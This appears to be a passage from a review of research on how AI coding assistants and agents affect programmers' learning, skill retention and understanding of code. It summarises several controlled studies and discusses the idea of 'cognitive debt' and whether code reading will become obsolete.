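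The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it cannot show whether the group with AI would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio. Participants received a flat fee and did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test agents. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding tools, and Shen did the research through its fellowship program. The result is unfavorable to those tools, but independent replications would make it more convincing.

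### What other learning experiments found

Other experiments with programming students agree that AI improves the work people hand in. They disagree on whether it reduces learning.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 computer science students write three short C functions using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the functions, and the web search group scored 69 percent. On questions about the tasks immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored lower, at 41 percent against 53. Two days later the gap was almost the same, at 39 percent against 52. Many of the questions were about details of the solutions students had submitted, so the scores partly reflect how well students remembered their own code rather than how well they learned to program.

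*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, describes a larger experiment with 275 students. One group used ChatGPT, one used an AI tutor that gave hints but not full solutions, and one had only web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the concepts or the code.

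In *Fast and Forgettable* (Gardella, Prather and colleagues, 2026), 22 students programmed for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. They performed better with Copilot. When they repeated the tasks alone a week later, they did slightly worse on the ones they had first done with Copilot, but the difference could be due to chance. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

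AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although the evidence for that smaller gap is weaker (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, more in the group with AI, which may explain about a fifth of the initial gain. Nobody did so on the second test. Across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations.

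The two experiments gave people different reasons to use AI, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Shen and Tamkin's. Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work quickly. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and the students with AI spent about as long on the assignment as the others, using some of the time they saved on writing to read and search for information. The subject probably matters too. A student can learn the facts about gene editing without drafting every sentence of an essay, but a programmer who never fixes a bug doesn't practice a skill the job requires.

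The tool's design can also change the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 percent. Students whose tutor withheld answers did better on the exam than students with the ordinary tutor.

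Two studies show something similar in programming. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 students each used one of three AI learning tools. Those whose tool had them write, run and debug code learned the most, although one of the other tools, a conventional chatbot, ran on the same model. The experiment had no group without AI. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-generated traces of what a program does as it runs. The traces improved students' immediate performance at TU Delft, mainly in a lesson on loops, but had no overall effect at a second university.

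### Do experienced developers lose skills?

We can infer little from the experiments on learning about people who already know how to program. Researchers have a theoretical reason to worry about them, which they call an irony of automation. When a machine takes over the routine work, people still have to handle its failures, but they lose the practice that the routine work gave them. Gardella and colleagues point out that programmers may be least prepared to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

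There is no direct evidence that relying on generated code weakens experienced developers' skills. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, discusses skill atrophy, but its evidence mainly concerns people who are still learning. That evidence includes the Trio trial and a study of 1,032 university students that linked dependence on AI to mental inertia and a lower capacity for innovation. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) recommends that companies guard against deskilling but does not measure it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 about how they work with agents, but did not test whether their skills had changed.

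Testing developers is a much more reliable way to find out whether their skills have weakened than asking them. In METR's trial, experienced developers could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, cite research that found worse spatial memory after habitual use of satellite navigation. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. Neither finding shows how relying on generated code affects programmers' skills.

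A direct test would measure how well experienced developers debug without AI, randomly assign half of them to work without it for six months, and then test everyone again. This would be hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. The test should also measure how quickly any lost skill comes back. Forgetting some syntax, which a developer may relearn in an afternoon, would matter far less than losing the ability to find the cause of a failure.

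### Who understands the program?

A skilled developer can still be unable to safely change a program they don't understand. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, rather than to produce the program itself. By a theory he meant the understanding that lets them adapt the program when demands change.

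Suppose the shop with the mailing list gives a discount to its first hundred subscribers, so the programmer who wrote `remove_duplicates` kept the addresses in their original order. A new programmer could see from the code that it preserves the order, but not why, and might sort the list to make it easier to read. The discounts would then go to the wrong people.

On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, but Naur wrote that its death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request to change it. A new team can revive it only by rebuilding the theory.

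Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies this idea to AI, using *cognitive debt* to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Developers who write code themselves, even messy code, have to form some idea of how it works, but they can accept generated code without doing so. A team may therefore gradually lose the ability to change its code even when the code is clean and passes its tests.

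Storey's main example is a team of students building a product in her entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The example illustrates the idea well but does not show that AI was the cause, since student teams without AI can also lose track of what they are building.

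*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. By that definition, a throwaway script that nobody will change creates hardly any debt, however little its author understands it. Practitioners in the study reported that the gaps became apparent when somebody had to change or explain the code.

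### Measuring how well people know their own code

Oertel and colleagues studied this question with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participant to find them. They didn't mention this test beforehand, so that nobody would study the code unusually carefully.

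| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5 percent | 80.0 percent | 66.9 percent |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time spent writing the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

People understood the code they had produced with AI less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. The time trade-off also looks quite favourable to AI, which saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the search for errors. A developer would have to return to the code about twenty times to lose the time saved. This leaves out the consequences of the errors that people missed, which could be far worse than the extra half minute. Some participants relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task. One explained their approach as "tests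 pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Understanding was significantly worse in this group.

Developers may understand their programs less well when a coding agent writes the code than when they write most of it themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe for a web browser. Half of them used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs, such as what would happen if a certain line changed. Agent users built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

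Next, everyone had to extend their game without the agent, for example by letting a player win by taking all four corners. Agent users did slightly better on average because they started from more complete games. When the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot users did better. The agent users' poorer understanding therefore hurt their performance, but their better starting code made up for it.

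Agent users who approved changes file by file scored higher on the questions than those who accepted everything automatically, but they already knew more about web programming. They still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reviewing code may not teach people as much about it as writing it does. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, but a better one would not necessarily help, since students have even less reason to read code that always works.

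Both experiments tested individuals on small programs they had just finished. Storey's claim is about teams over months of work, and no experiment has tested it. Researchers could adapt the method in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which compares developers' explanations of a solution with the code they submitted. In a team, they could ask each member to explain the same part of the program and count the correct explanations.

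### Is cognitive debt always bad?

Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, compares cognitive debt to financial leverage, which can multiply both gains and losses. A startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may sensibly move fast and put off understanding its code, because it may throw most of it away.

This defence is reasonable for debt that a team takes on deliberately. But unlike a borrower, who knows how much they owe, a team may not find out how little it understands until an urgent change goes wrong. Storey lists some warning signs, such as developers who hesitate to touch the code, changes with unexpected results, and heavy reliance on one or two people who know how the system works.

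To limit cognitive debt, Storey suggests that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. This would give up much of the speed companies want from agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, almost a third of pull requests no longer had any human review. Storey also recommends sessions where developers explain code they did not write, and written records of why the team made each decision. These are sensible ideas, but according to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has shown which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

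### Will reading code go the way of assembly language?

Programmers used to write in assembly language, where each line corresponds to roughly one instruction for the processor. Few can write it today, and most never need to, because compilers generate it for them. If models write all the code, perhaps programmers can safely forget Python too.

The comparison with compilers holds only in part. A compiler follows fixed rules and is very rarely wrong, so someone who understands the Python can ignore the assembly. A request to a coding agent, like the shop manager's, leaves many decisions open. Often only the generated code shows how the agent made them, so somebody has to check them by reading the code or thinking of the right test.

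Shen and Tamkin mention two closer precedents. Factory robots turned manual workers into supervisors, and accounting software freed accountants from calculation to concentrate on tax strategy. In both cases, people remained responsible for the result and had to know enough to notice mistakes, such as a figure in the accounts that cannot be right.

Some programming skills, like long division, probably matter less once a machine can do the work. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering syntax to matter less in future. Participants with AI did worse on the remaining questions, which tested understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Their lower scores therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that developers no longer need to remember syntax.

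A more serious objection is that nobody will have to do these things without AI either, so a quiz without it is like an accounting exam without a calculator. Models already find many bugs and will find more. But agents still misjudge code, including their own, and a person who cannot debug has no independent way to tell when an agent's diagnosis is wrong. The objection will become stronger as checks improve, because users have little reason to read a program's code if a proof covers everything that matters about it. Somebody will still have to judge whether the specification is right.

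It is unclear whether people can learn to write and judge specifications without first spending years writing code. If they cannot, the profession will have trouble training new experts, even if current experts keep their skills. *Vibe Coding* predicts that companies that stop hiring junior developers today will have no senior ones in five to ten years. Companies could hire seniors trained elsewhere, but they cannot all do so at once, and each has an incentive to leave the training to the others.
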